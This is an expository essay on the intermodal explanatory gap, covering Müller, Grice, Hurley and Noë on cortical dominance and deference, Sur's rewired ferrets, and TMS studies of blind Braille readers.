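# Sensory substitution, rewired brains and what makes an experience visual or auditory

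## What could make an experience visual, auditory or tactile

A sensory modality is a sense, such as sight, hearing or touch, together with the kind of experience that goes with it. Seeing a bell, hearing it ring and feeling its rim are different kinds of experience. Philosophers use the term "phenomenal character" for what an experience is like for the person who has it. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what gives an experience the character of one sense rather than another. Ordinarily, a person who sees a bell is using their eyes, the visual parts of their brain are active, and the view shifts when they turn their head. Any of these could be what makes the experience visual. But one can occur without the others in people whose brains have unusual wiring, and in users of sensory substitution devices, which deliver through one sense information that people normally get through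 another.

When somebody looks at the bell, signals from the eyes reach the visual cortex, part of the brain's folded outer layer at the back of the head. When the bell rings, signals from the ears reach the auditory cortex, at the sides. In both places, nerve cells fire and pass signals to other nerve cells. Examining the cells more closely does not obviously explain why activity at the back accompanies seeing and activity at the sides accompanies hearing. In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003), the philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë imagine a microscopic alien who lands in the visual system and watches the cells fire, but cannot tell whether any experience is occurring, whether it is visual, or whether it is of something red.

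Each of these failures matches what philosophers call an explanatory gap, where knowledge of the neurons seems to leave the experience unexplained. Hurley and Noë call the question of why neural activity comes with any experience at all the absolute gap. They distinguish it from two comparative gaps, which arise only once there is some experience to compare. The intermodal gap concerns why certain activity gives rise to visual rather than auditory experience, and the intramodal gap concerns why it gives rise to an experience of red rather than green. Hurley and Noë work only on the comparative gaps, which is sensible because a researcher can change the wiring of a nervous system and ask how the experience changes without first knowing why there is experience. The subject here is the intermodal gap. Differences within a sense matter to it mainly because the similarities among colours, or among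 sounds, may be part of what makes a sense the sense it is.

### Specific nerve energies

The German physiologist Johannes Müller (1801–1858) gave an influential early answer in his handbook of human physiology. His doctrine of specific nerve energies consists of ten laws, which Isaac (2019), in *Realism without Tears I*, sorts into generalisations from experiment, theoretical conclusions and conjectures. The experiments show that causes and sensations vary independently. An electric current can stimulate all five senses, producing a different sensation in each. A vibrating tuning fork tickles the skin but makes no sound there. Different causes can also produce the same kind of sensation, as when pressure on the eyeball produces colours, just as light does. Müller concluded that a sensation conveys a condition of the sensory nerve rather than a quality of the external object, and that each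 kind of nerve has its own characteristic quality, or "energy".

The psychologist J. W. Bridges objected in 1912 that sensations from unusual causes always feel different from normal ones. The taste of a battery is not much like the taste of food. Perhaps Müller counted both as tastes only because both involve the tongue. If so, he assumed the link between organ and sensation that he needed to establish. Isaac replies that people use the same vocabulary for both kinds of sensation. Someone who presses on an eyeball and sees purple can compare that purple with the purple of a flower. On this view, two sensations belong to the same sense if a person can compare them. Comparability is a relation between experiences, so this criterion does not refer to nerves or organs.

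In his seventh law, Müller admitted that he did not know whether the quality of a sensation depends on the nerve itself or on the part of the brain or spinal cord that the nerve reaches. Isaac points out that all of Müller's evidence favours the brain, including a patient who went on having visions after losing an eye. He attributes Müller's hesitation to phrenology, which assigned mental faculties to regions of the brain and had recently fallen into disrepute, discrediting the general idea of localisation as well. Hurley and Noë read Müller as holding that neural activity is visual because stimulation of the retina set it off. Two different ideas can therefore be traced to him, that the signal's source determines the quality of a sensation and that its destination does. They never conflict in a normal nervous system. Hurley and Noë also doubt that either idea explains the difference between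 seeing and hearing, because it remains unclear why the place where signals start or end should produce that difference.

### Grice's four criteria

The philosopher H. P. Grice came at the senses from another side in "Some Remarks about the Senses", an essay of 1962 that Noë and Thompson (2002) reprinted in *Vision and Mind*. Suppose that some creature has a faculty unlike any human one. When would it count as a new sense, and when as a familiar sense working through a strange organ? Grice listed four things that might settle it:

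- the properties perceived, such as colour for sight, or loudness and pitch for hearing;
- the character of the experience, which he took to be open to introspection;
- the stimulus, such as light, sound waves or contact;
- the organ and the way it connects to the brain.

Grice did not insist on choosing one criterion, and thought it likely that several work together. Gray (2012), in *On the Nature of the Senses*, finds it unclear whether Grice was describing how people tell the senses apart or recommending a way to do it.

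Most of Grice's argument concerns whether the properties we perceive could distinguish the senses without appeal to the character of the experience. His example is a man with a half-crown on one palm and a penny on the other, who reports that the half-crown looks larger although the two coins feel the same size. If we define seeing as perceiving colour and spatial properties, and feeling as perceiving warmth, hardness and spatial properties, his report becomes a list that doesn't show which judgement of size belongs to sight: the coins seem to have certain colours, to have a certain warmth, to be unequal in size, and to be equal in size.

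Grice considered repairing the proposal with a test. If the inequality in size disappears along with the colours, say when the man shuts his eyes, while the equality remains along with the warmth, then the inequality must be visual. He was not satisfied with this test, because the coins might look unequal only while the man was also touching them, and then it would not settle the question. A creature might also have two senses that detect exactly the same properties. And nobody uses such a test, since people are never in doubt about whether they are seeing a size or feeling it. Grice therefore thought that attempts to distinguish the senses by the properties perceived tend to reintroduce the character of the experience.

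The criteria can also conflict. Macpherson, in *The Space of Sensory Modalities*, describes snakes with pits below their eyes that detect infrared radiation. Like human sight, the pits give information about solid objects at a distance, but they respond to wavelengths longer than those of visible light, and it is unclear whether they count as eyes. Bats that navigate by echo also detect solid objects at a distance, but with ears and sound waves. Macpherson concludes that the senses differ by degree and that all four criteria should be used to classify them. Human touch is also hard to classify, because it takes in pressure, heat and vibration and has no clearly bounded organ. Ratcliffe, in *What is Touch?*, argues that no criterion or set of criteria distinguishes it from the other senses.

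Zoologists may well be able to accept this, but calling echolocation a kind of hearing, or a kind of sight, would not tell anyone what it is like for the bat, if it is like anything. The intermodal gap is a problem about explaining the character of the experience, and the organ, the stimulus and the properties perceived are at most possible explanations.

### Four candidate answers

There are four candidate explanations of what makes an experience visual, auditory or tactile. The first is *cortical location*, the idea that an experience is visual because the visual cortex is active, wherever the signals came from. A rival explanation, *source of input*, descends from Müller's work and says that an experience is visual because the signals began in the eyes, whichever part of the brain processes them.

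Hurley and Noë favour a third answer, *sensorimotor contingencies*, the regular ways sensory input changes as the perceiver or the object moves. For example, blinking interrupts sight but not hearing. If such patterns make an experience visual, signals that follow them could support something like seeing even when they arrive through the skin.

The last candidate is *relational structure*, the pattern of relations among experiences, described without saying what the experiences are in themselves. For example, orange resembles red more than it resembles green. Together, such facts form a pattern that might be unique to sight.

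These answers are compatible. For instance, the eye's connection to the brain could matter only because of the relations it sets up there. But the answers differ in which systems they could apply to. An artificial system has no cortex or retina, so the answers based on location and source would need restating before they applied to it. Sensorimotor contingencies require a system that moves, or at least acts on its input. Relational structure requires only internal states that resemble one another to different degrees.

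### Dominance and deference

In a normal brain, signals from each sense organ reach their usual area, so location and source always predict the same kind of experience. The two can be separated only if signals reach an area they would not normally reach, which is known as neural rerouting. In Hurley and Noë's simple scheme, input A normally goes to area 1, where activity gives rise to the A-feeling, and input B normally goes to area 2, where activity gives rise to the B-feeling. After rerouting, area 2 has no connection to B, because surgery or injury cut it or because it never formed, and receives signals from A instead. What is it like for the subject when A activates area 2?

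If the subject has the B-feeling, the area has kept its usual *qualitative expression*, Hurley and Noë's term for the kind of experience that activity in a brain area produces. They call this cortical dominance. If the subject has the A-feeling, the area's qualitative expression has changed to suit the new input, which they call cortical deference. Suppose A is signals from the eye and B is signals from the ear, so that area 1 is visual cortex and area 2 is auditory cortex. A flash of light now triggers activity in auditory cortex. The subject would experience sound under dominance and light under deference. The same scheme works within a single sense, for example with touches to the face as A and touches to the arm as B.

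If cortical location determines whether an experience is visual or auditory, we should expect dominance. Deference counts against that view, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the source of input is what matters. When signals from an eye reach a new area, they still change as the eye moves, and neighbouring points of light still produce neighbouring signals. If the area then gives rise to visual experience, the reason might be the organ the signals come from, the way they change with movement or the relations among them. Hurley and Noë are careful to say only that cortex *appears* to defer to the source.

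Hurley and Noë deny that deference refutes neural supervenience, the claim that experience depends wholly on the brain, so that there is no difference in experience without some difference in neural properties. In deference, activity in the same area goes with hearing in one subject and seeing in another, but the activity may have different neural properties in each. For example, auditory cortex that receives signals from the eye may fire in different patterns from auditory cortex that receives signals from the ear. It could therefore still be true that two subjects whose brains matched in every neural respect would have to have the same experience. Deference rules out only the narrower claim that the location of the activity is enough to determine what kind of experience it is.

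### Quality spaces, isomorphism and structuralism

Relational structure is the most abstract of the candidates. Researchers can describe it with a quality space, a map of the qualities a perceiver can experience, in which distance represents dissimilarity. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, explain how researchers draw one for colour. Participants judge, for example, whether purple or orange looks more like blue. An algorithm then converts many such judgements into positions, with similar colours close together. The hues form a ring, although the wavelengths of light form a line, so the map does not simply reproduce the physical order of wavelengths. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, instead builds quality spaces from just noticeable differences, the smallest differences between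 two stimuli that a perceiver can detect.

*Common sense about qualities and senses* (Ross, 2007) describes how experimenters can also test animals. They train an animal to respond to one stimulus and then measure how the response weakens as the stimulus changes. This gradual weakening gives an estimate of how similar the stimuli are for the animal.

The map's accuracy depends on the judgements used to make it. In 1916 the psychologist Hans Henning arranged smells in a prism with six primary odours at its corners. He and two collaborators had chosen these six after a walk through a botanical garden. Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions the space of smells has. Paßler and Doerig therefore treat a quality space, which is built from behaviour, as a stand-in for the structure of experience.

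To see what it means for two such maps to match, suppose one person rates how different three colours are from each other, then does the same for a flute note, an oboe note and a drumbeat. The figures are invented, and a larger number means a greater difference.

| Pair of colours | Distance | Pair of sounds | Distance |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| blue and purple | 2 | flute and oboe | 2 |
| purple and orange | 5 | oboe and drum | 5 |
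| blue and orange | 6 | flute and drum | 6 |

If we match blue with the flute, purple with the oboe and orange with the drum, every distance on the left equals the corresponding distance on the right. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching that preserves every relation under consideration. If *f* takes each colour to its sound, then *d*(*x*, *y*) = *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) for every pair of colours *x* and *y*.

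There are six ways of pairing three colours with three sounds, and only this one preserves the distances. If blue went with the oboe and purple with the flute, the distance of 5 between purple and orange would be matched with the distance of 6 between the flute and the drum. No other pairing works because the three distances within each set are all different. If both 5s were 6s, orange would be equally far from blue and purple, and the drum would be equally far from the flute and the oboe. The swapped pairing would then preserve every distance too, so the distances would no longer determine whether blue goes with the flute or the oboe.

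The phrase "under consideration" also matters. A rating of 5 for colours may not mean the same amount of difference as a rating of 5 for sounds. A researcher could count just noticeable differences in both senses, or require only that the order of the distances stay the same. More pairs of maps would meet the second requirement.

An isomorphism matches relations within one sense to relations within another, so it does not require a colour to be similar to a sound. Ross notes that a chain of barely distinguishable steps leads from red to any other colour, but not from red to C-sharp.

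Structuralism here is the view that the relations among experiences fix their phenomenal character, so that what it is like to see purple depends entirely on how that experience resembles and differs from others. Part of the view's appeal is that people find it very hard to describe blue on its own but easy to say that it is more like purple than orange. Some researchers are also encouraged by the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory which shows that an object's relations to all other objects determine it, but only up to isomorphism. The lemma therefore cannot distinguish two things that stand in all the same relations. Fleming and Shea (2024) describe a more modest hypothesis, on which relations make up part of phenomenal character. The structuralists whom Paßler and Doerig discuss also claim that the neural states behind blue are more similar to those behind purple than to those behind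 orange.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether matching relations are enough to make two experiences the same. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, think they are not. They work within integrated information theory, which identifies each experience with a structure of causes and effects in the physical system that supports it. They distinguish an experience's own structure from its relations to other experiences, and hold that matching relations are necessary for two experiences to be the same but are not direct evidence that they are. The invented table lends their caution some support, since nobody would conclude from it that seeing blue is like hearing a flute. A structuralist can answer that three colours and three sounds are a tiny sample, and that the match would break down once the comparison included brightness, loudness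 and everything else that people see and hear. This prediction about the full quality spaces of sight and hearing could turn out to be false.

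## Ferrets whose eyes were connected to the auditory cortex

From the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that signals about light reached the auditory cortex. Hurley and Noë treat these animals as a case of deference, which would mean that a ferret has a visual experience rather than an auditory one when light activates its auditory cortex. Ferrets cannot report what they experience, so the evidence comes from the anatomy of the rewired cortex and from how the animals responded when a light came on.

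### How the surgery redirects fibres from the eye

In a normal ferret, the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, sends fibres to two main places. One is the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. The other is the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus that sends fibres to the primary visual cortex, or V1. The thalamus lies deep in the brain, and most sensory signals pass through it on their way to the cortex. Signals from the ear pass through the inferior colliculus, also in the midbrain, then through another relay in the thalamus, the medial geniculate nucleus, to the primary auditory cortex, or A1.

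The surgery removes one target of the retinal fibres, the superior colliculus, and cuts the auditory relay, the medial geniculate nucleus, off from the ear. Retinal fibres that would have ended in the superior colliculus grow into the nearby auditory relay instead. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, operated on ferrets one day after birth, destroying the superior colliculus and the input to the medial geniculate nucleus. Mao and Pallas (2013), in *Cross-Modal Plasticity Results in Increased Inhibition in Primary Auditory Cortical Areas*, describe a version that rewires only the left side. Within 24 hours of birth, they burned away the surface layer of the left superior colliculus and the core of the inferior colliculus on both sides. They also cut the bundle of fibres from the left inferior colliculus to the thalamus.

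Damage to the superior colliculus alone is enough to send retinal fibres to unusual places. Desgent and Ptito (2012), in *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, review experiments in which this damage in newborn hamsters led to four times the normal number of retinal connections in another visual part of the thalamus. To get a strong connection to the auditory relay, researchers also cut that relay's own input. If they cut the input to the touch relay instead, the retinal fibres grow there and cells in the touch cortex come to respond to light, so the effect is not limited to hearing. Desgent and Ptito add that nobody had yet worked out which molecules and cells guide the fibres to their new targets.

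The surgeons did not operate on the cortex or on the fibres that run to it from the thalamus. In a newborn ferret those fibres have not yet grown into the cortex, so A1 matured while receiving signals from the eye. These signals differed slightly from the ones V1 receives. According to Sharma and colleagues, most of the redirected fibres come from W cells, one class of retinal cell, while V1 gets its signals from X and Y cells, though Desgent and Ptito describe redirected fibres from all three classes. Angelucci, Clasca and colleagues (1997), in *Experimentally Induced Retinal Projections to the Ferret Auditory Thalamus*, found that the redirected fibres also ended in an unusual arrangement of scattered clusters, with separate clusters for each eye.

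### What the auditory cortex became

Normal A1 contains a map of pitch. The preferred frequency of its cells changes along one direction and stays the same along the other. A map of the visual field needs two directions, left to right and up to down. Sur's group found such a map in the A1 of rewired ferrets, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring points in the visual field. This is surprising because the fibres from thalamus to cortex had kept their usual arrangement by pitch, which could order the map along only one direction. The order in the other direction probably came from the activity of the eyes, since neighbouring points on the retina tend to be active together.

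Single cells in A1 changed as well. Many cells in V1 respond best to an edge or stripe at a particular angle, and cells that prefer similar angles sit together in patches called orientation modules. Where several patches meet, the preferred angle turns steadily around the meeting point, like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma and colleagues looked for this arrangement in A1 by showing ferrets stripes at different angles and measuring small changes in the light reflected from the exposed cortex, which indicate where cells are active. They found patches and pinwheels in the A1 of four rewired ferrets. In two normal ferrets, A1 did not respond to the stripes.

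The researchers then recorded from 42 individual cells in rewired A1 and 48 in normal V1. The cells in rewired A1 responded about as strongly as those in V1 and were about as selective for angle. A second auditory area, which receives signals from A1, also contained cells selective for angle, so the effect extended beyond the first stage of the cortex.

The layout of the cells was less orderly than in V1. Patches were larger and less regularly spaced, with only a quarter as many pinwheels in a given area. Sharma and colleagues also traced the horizontal connections, which link cells at different places within the same cortical area. They injected a tracer at one spot and counted the clusters of cells connected to that spot.

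| Feature | V1, normal ferrets | A1, rewired ferrets | A1, normal ferrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | no response to the patterns |
| Clusters of cells connected with one spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Length of the connected region | 4.8 mm | 4.0 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Direction in which it is longest | midline to side | midline to side | front to back |

In normal A1, the connected region is longest along the line of cells that share a preferred pitch. In rewired A1, it is longest at right angles to that line, as though the map of pitch no longer determined which cells were connected. The connections tended to link patches that preferred the same angle, as they do in V1. The researchers had changed only the input to the thalamus, so they concluded that the pattern of incoming activity can shape circuits in the cortex, within limits. The groups of animals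 were small, and failing to find a difference between cells in A1 and V1 does not prove that there is none, but the differences between rewired and normal A1 are harder to attribute to chance.

### What remained auditory, and the cost to hearing

Hurley and Noë, drawing on earlier anatomical work by Sarah Pallas and Sur, note that rewired A1 stayed connected with other auditory areas and formed no new connections with visual cortex. This matters for the experiments on behaviour because when a light activates A1, the signal goes on to areas that would normally receive signals about sound.

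A1 also still responded to sound, but less precisely. Mao and Pallas report that cells in the auditory cortex of their rewired ferrets responded to a wider range of frequencies than normal, and that the map of pitch was less orderly. They wanted to know whether a loss of inhibition was the cause, since inhibition normally sharpens a cell's responses and often weakens when an area loses its input. Of the 79 cells they recorded from in five rewired ferrets, 55 were auditory and 24 were multisensory, meaning they responded to both sound and visual stimulation, or that one altered their response to the other.

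Inhibition was stronger than normal in the rewired cortex. When Mao and Pallas blocked it with a drug, cells responded more strongly to sound and to a wider range of frequencies, and both effects were larger in rewired ferrets than in normal ones. The rewired cortex also contained more of the enzyme that makes the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. With inhibition blocked, some cells that had seemed purely auditory also responded to visual stimulation, so inhibition had been suppressing part of the input from the eyes.

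In Hurley and Noë's scheme, an area loses one input completely and gains another. In these ferrets, however, signals from both the ear and the eye reached the auditory cortex, and sometimes the same cell. If a ferret used this one area both to hear sounds and to see lights, that would count against the idea that cortical location determines the kind of experience. But Mao and Pallas recorded from anaesthetised animals, so their results don't show what a waking ferret would have experienced, or even how it would have behaved.

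### Light on one side, sound on the other

Pallas began the behavioural experiment as a postdoctoral researcher in Sur's laboratory, and Laurie von Melchner completed it. They published it with Sur in 2000. Georgia State University, where Pallas later had her own laboratory, says the experiment was meant to challenge the idea that each sensory area has a fixed label, so that activity in auditory cortex always produces a sensation of sound. That idea fits Müller's observation about pressure on the eyeball.

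The researchers rewired only one hemisphere. Each hemisphere receives signals mainly from the opposite half of the visual field, so the researchers could choose which hemisphere a light would reach by where they placed it. The ferrets first learned, using the normal hemisphere, to go to one side for a reward after a light and to the other side after a sound. They were then shown a light where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), a blog post about a review of the experiment, explains that the ferrets should go to the side for sound if the light seemed more like a sound to them, and to the side for light if it seemed more like a light. They went to the side for light.

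This would mean little if the ferret had detected the light through its visual cortex. The surgery at birth left the lateral geniculate nucleus in place, so the rewired hemisphere might still have had a working route there from the eye. The researchers therefore destroyed parts of the brain in trained animals and tested them again. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reproduces the scores of one ferret, which responded correctly to both lights and sounds at a high rate before these operations. Destroying the visual relays in the thalamus didn't significantly change its scores. Destroying the rewired A1 greatly reduced its correct responses to light but not to sound, which its normal hemisphere could presumably still process. The ferret could evidently still follow the rules of the task and move to the correct side, so the damage had not simply made it confused or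 unwell.

Together, the two operations provide good evidence that A1 was processing the light. In a second experiment, the ferrets used the rewired pathway to distinguish striped patterns by stripe width. They could not make out stripes as fine as the normal visual pathway can, which is unsurprising if the fibres from the eye were sparse and of an unusual type. Still, to distinguish the patterns at all, the pathway has to preserve some information about where the light falls, which is not needed to detect that a light has come on.

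### Hamsters without a visual cortex and mice that feared a light

Frost and his colleagues published similar experiments with hamsters in the same year. Their rewired hamsters had no visual cortex, yet Desgent and Ptito report that they learned visual tasks as well as normal hamsters did. When the researchers destroyed the auditory cortex, the animals lost this ability and behaved like ordinary hamsters without a visual cortex. The hamsters provide stronger evidence than the ferrets that auditory cortex can do work that normally depends on visual cortex. They provide less evidence about the kind of experience involved, because an animal can learn to tell two visual patterns apart without treating either as a light rather than a sound. A hamster that heard a different noise for each pattern could pass the same test.

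An experiment on mice seems at first to point the other way. Mice learn to fear a sound much faster than a light. According to MIT News' *Adult brain shows more plasticity than previously believed*, a mouse that heard a sound before a mild foot shock froze at the sound after a single repetition, but mice needed many more repetitions to fear a light. In *Acceleration of visually cued conditioned fear through the auditory pathway* (2004), Newton, Ellsworth and colleagues used this difference to test rewired mice, whose auditory thalamus received signals from the eyes. These mice learned to fear the light faster than normal mice did.

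Newton and colleagues attribute the difference in learning speed to connections between the thalamus and the lateral amygdala, a part of the brain that is critical for learning fear. The auditory thalamus connects to it directly, whereas the visual thalamus reaches it mainly by indirect routes. In a rewired mouse, the light's signal takes the direct route, which need not pass through the auditory cortex. The mouse could therefore learn quickly regardless of whether the light looked like a light, sounded like a tone or was like neither. MIT News wrote that the mice responded to the light "as if they had heard it". That would suggest dominance and make the mice a counterexample to the ferrets, but the connections to the amygdala are a simpler explanation.

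The mice are a reason for caution in interpreting the ferrets' behavior. They show that an animal can respond to a light in a way typical of sound because of where the signal goes, and that this response doesn't tell us what the light is like for the animal. The ferrets' choice can't have quite the same explanation, because the connections beyond A1 remained auditory. If those connections had determined the choice, as they seem to have determined the fear response in the mice, we would expect the ferrets to have gone to the side for sound. Something about the activity in A1 must have enabled the rest of the ferret's brain to distinguish it from activity caused by sound.

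### Block's doubt about the ferrets

The philosopher Ned Block doubted that the ferrets' experience had changed. Hurley and Noë, who report his doubt, agree that the experiment leaves room for it. The rewired cortex clearly carries new information and has a new role in guiding behaviour. This does not establish that activity there now gives rise to visual experience, since the ferrets' choice between two sides is itself behaviour.

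The ferret had only two options, so it couldn't report "neither". Suppose that a light in the rewired half of its visual field produced an experience unlike ordinary sight or hearing, but which had a definite position and shifted whenever the ferret moved its eyes. This would have more in common with seeing a light than with hearing a tone, so the ferret might well go left. The result shows that the ferret treated the stimulus as more like a light than like a sound, but not how much like a light it was.

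The ferrets had also had their whole lives to get used to their wiring. When a ferret turns its head, a lamp in the normal half of its visual field can move into the rewired half. If the lamp looked bright in one half and seemed to hum in the other, the ferret could have learned over months that the brightness and the hum came from the same object. In the experiment, it would then have gone to the side for lights because it recognised a lamp, even though it was hearing a hum.

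This explanation works only if the hum differs from the sounds used in training. If light had produced an experience just like those sounds through A1, the ferret should have gone to the side for sound at least some of the time. The experiment therefore counts against the simplest version of dominance, on which activity in A1 feels like ordinary hearing whatever caused it. It does not rule out a version on which the experience is auditory but recognisably different from the training sounds, though this is harder to believe than that the ferrets just saw the light.

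A fuller test would compare more than two stimuli. Using the method Ross describes for animals, researchers could train a ferret on one light in the normal half of its visual field, then test it with brighter, dimmer or flickering lights in the rewired half and with a range of sounds. If lights in the rewired half fell into the same pattern of similarities as other lights, and far from every sound, the story of the humming lamp would be very hard to believe. A structuralist would consider the question settled. Block could reply that the test had measured only what the ferret treats as similar, and that a creature might treat two experiences alike when they differ in character. They would then disagree about whether anything is left to explain, and experiments on ferrets could not resolve that.

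Hurley and Noë accordingly put more weight on blind people whose visual cortex responds to touch, who can describe what they feel.

### A new input in a changed cortex

Even if the rewired ferrets did see, it is unclear why. In his book *Out of Our Heads* (2009), Noë took the basic lesson of Sur's experiments to be that experience can change in character while the neural activity behind it stays the same. This would seriously undermine the view that experience depends wholly on the brain. *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010), a post on the blog The Bounds of Cognition, objects that the surgery changed the internal structure of A1 as well as its input, and cites the study by Sharma and colleagues as evidence.

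The objection is correct. Cells in rewired A1 prefer stripes at particular angles, which cells in normal A1 do not, and they connect to each other in a different pattern. Nobody has shown that activity in rewired auditory cortex during seeing is the same as activity in normal auditory cortex during hearing, and the evidence suggests that it is very different. Noë's claim in the book also goes further than his paper with Hurley, which allows for such changes.

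The experiment therefore can't distinguish between two explanations. The ferret may see because the signals in A1 come from its eyes, or because A1 has grown circuits like those of visual cortex. In the second case, the eyes matter only because they caused those circuits to form. Someone who thinks the brain area determines the kind of experience can fall back on this second explanation and say that the kind of circuit matters rather than its position in the head. Distinguishing the two would require signals from the eye to reach an auditory cortex that had kept its normal structure. In the ferrets, the new input arrived before the cortex had matured, so A1 never had normal auditory circuits and visual signals at the same time.

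The second explanation also has a weakness. The new circuits only partly resemble those of V1, and if they make the experience visual, it is unclear how much resemblance is needed. Rewired A1 has as many clusters of connected cells as V1 but far fewer pinwheels, and nobody knows whether either feature is related to the difference between seeing and hearing.

Makin and Krakauer doubt that A1 took on a new function. They accept that it received a new input and that its cells came to prefer particular angles. But they argue that to choose between light and sound, the ferret only had to detect a light, and any primary sensory area can detect a signal. They point out that the original researchers also thought the primary sensory areas might perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. The experiment with stripes of different widths weakens this argument a little, because it required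 more than detection. However, neither task tested whether the ferrets used the cells' preference for particular angles.

If Makin and Krakauer are right that these areas share basic operations, those operations cannot be what makes one experience visual and another auditory. The difference would have to come from something more specific, such as the detailed pattern of connections or one of the alternative explanations to cortical location. Makin and Krakauer also ask whether the experiment would have worked if the retinal fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks the architecture that A1 and V1 share. If a ferret rewired this way still went to the side for light, that would be much better evidence that the input matters more than the kind of cortex that receives it.

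## Blind Braille readers whose visual cortex is stimulated

Unlike ferrets, blind people whose visual cortex responds to touch can say what they feel, and Hurley and Noë think that these reports rule out Block's doubt. In people who have been blind from an early age, signals from the fingertips come to activate the visual cortex without any surgery to reroute the nerves. Dominance predicts that they will see something when this happens, such as flashes of light, while deference predicts that they will feel a touch.

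### The visual cortex during Braille reading

Braille represents letters as patterns of raised dots, read with a fingertip. In 1996 the neuroscientist Norihiro Sadato and colleagues reported that blind people's primary visual cortex becomes more active when they read Braille. In *Neural networks for Braille reading by the blind* (1998), Sadato, Pascual-Leone and colleagues studied eight blind readers in more detail. They injected the readers with radioactive water and scanned their brains to see where blood flow increased, a sign of neural activity. Strings of eight Braille characters appeared under one index finger every 2.4 seconds. The readers had to pick out an occasional non-word from a list of words, or an occasional word from a list of non-words, and were right about 96% of the time. Their primary visual cortex was more active than at rest whichever hand they used, and its activity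 did not differ significantly between the two kinds of list.

In a second experiment, six other blind people and ten sighted people used the right index finger to compare the angles or widths of two grooves, or the shapes of embossed letters. The blind participants were right 92.5% of the time and the sighted ones 87.1%, a difference that was not significant. In the blind participants, activity rose in parts of the visual cortex and fell in the secondary touch area, while the sighted participants showed the opposite pattern. Skin contact alone is not enough to activate blind people's primary visual cortex, which did not respond when they merely swept a finger over a uniform field of dots with nothing to tell apart.

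A brain area may be active during a task without contributing to it. *In a Case of Longstanding Low Vision Regions of Visual Cortex* (Silson, Gouws and colleagues, 2022) describes a person with very poor sight who can read highly magnified print and Braille. The part of this person's visual cortex that normally handles the centre of gaze responds to Braille characters under the finger. But after interfering with this area using magnetic pulses, the researchers concluded that it played no causal role in telling the characters apart.

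There is better evidence that the visual cortex helps people blind from birth to read Braille. Pascual-Leone, Amedi and colleagues (2005), in *The Plastic Human Brain Cortex*, describe a woman, blind from birth, who had learned Braille at six and could read 120 to 150 symbols a minute. Strokes then damaged the visual cortex on both sides of her brain, and she could no longer read. She could still feel the dots, judge the roughness of a surface, tell coins apart and find her house key among others, but she could not judge the distance between two Braille dots. She had evidently needed her visual cortex to work out fine patterns, but not to feel what she touched.

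### Pulses that disturb reading

Transcranial magnetic stimulation lets researchers briefly interfere with a brain area without surgery. A coil held against the scalp produces a magnetic pulse, which sets off electrical activity in the cortex underneath. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and his colleagues asked people who had become blind early in life to identify Braille characters or embossed Roman letters while these pulses were applied to their visual cortex. The pulses led the blind participants to make more mistakes, but had no such effect on sighted participants who felt the embossed letters.

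Pascual-Leone, who worked on the experiment, and his colleagues report that the blind participants also said some dots felt "flatter" or "less sharp and less well-defined". A few people felt dots that were not there, and others reported missing dots. Pulses to the visual cortex distorted what these readers felt, whereas in sighted people they distort what is seen. Hurley and Noë conclude that activity in these readers' visual cortex has a tactile qualitative expression, meaning that it is experienced as touch.

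Pascual-Leone and colleagues describe a later experiment on the timing of the pulses. A single pulse to the touch cortex 20 to 40 milliseconds after a Braille character touched the finger often prevented blind participants from noticing the character. If they did notice it, they could identify it. When the pulse went to the visual cortex after 50 to 80 milliseconds, they generally knew that something had touched them but could not tell which character it was. The touch cortex seems to register the contact first, and the visual cortex then helps to identify the pattern.

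Kupers, Pappens and Maertens de Noordhout (2007), in *rTMS of the occipital cortex abolishes Braille reading and repetition priming*, found that blind readers made significantly more errors after a series of pulses to the visual cortex, but not after a series to the touch cortex. This is evidence against the possibility that pulses to the visual cortex cause the reading errors by spreading to the touch cortex and disrupting it. If they did, pulses aimed directly at the touch cortex should have been at least as harmful.

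Even so, an area can help to analyse what the fingers touch without being where the feeling of touch arises. Kupers, Pietrini and colleagues (2011), in *The nature of consciousness in the visually deprived brain*, cite a 1999 experiment in which pulses to the visual cortex made *sighted* people worse at judging the orientation of a grating by touch. The pulses gave them no touch sensations, and stimulating this area in sighted people typically causes flashes of light. Hurley and Noë had relied on a contrast with sighted people, whose touch they thought such pulses left unaffected, but that contrast does not hold for every task. So Cohen's result shows that the visual cortex of blind readers contributes to touch, but not that activity there feels like touch.

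### Pulses felt on the tongue and fingers

A pulse to the visual cortex would be more telling if it produced a touch sensation when nothing was touching the person. Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, looked for this effect. They trained people blind from birth and blindfolded sighted people for a week to use a tongue display unit, which converts a camera or computer image into a pattern of weak electrical pulses on the tongue. They stimulated the visual cortex before and after the training.

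Before training, the sighted participants saw flashes and the blind participants did not. After training, blind participants felt a brief tingling on the tongue. Its strength, extent and position depended on which part of the visual cortex the researchers stimulated. The sighted participants had learned to use the device equally well, but none of them felt anything on the tongue. Blind participants with more sites that produced tingling tended to have had a larger area of visual cortex active in an earlier brain scan, taken while they used the device.

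The same laboratory then tested blind Braille readers. Some of them felt touches in their fingers when a pulse reached the visual cortex, and different sites corresponded to different fingers. Sighted people who did not know Braille saw only flashes. The number of effective sites varied considerably from person to person, and the participant with the most sensations was the best reader. In their 2011 review, Kupers and colleagues call the two studies the first direct demonstration that activity in a remapped visual cortex feels tactile, and they count both as cases of deference.

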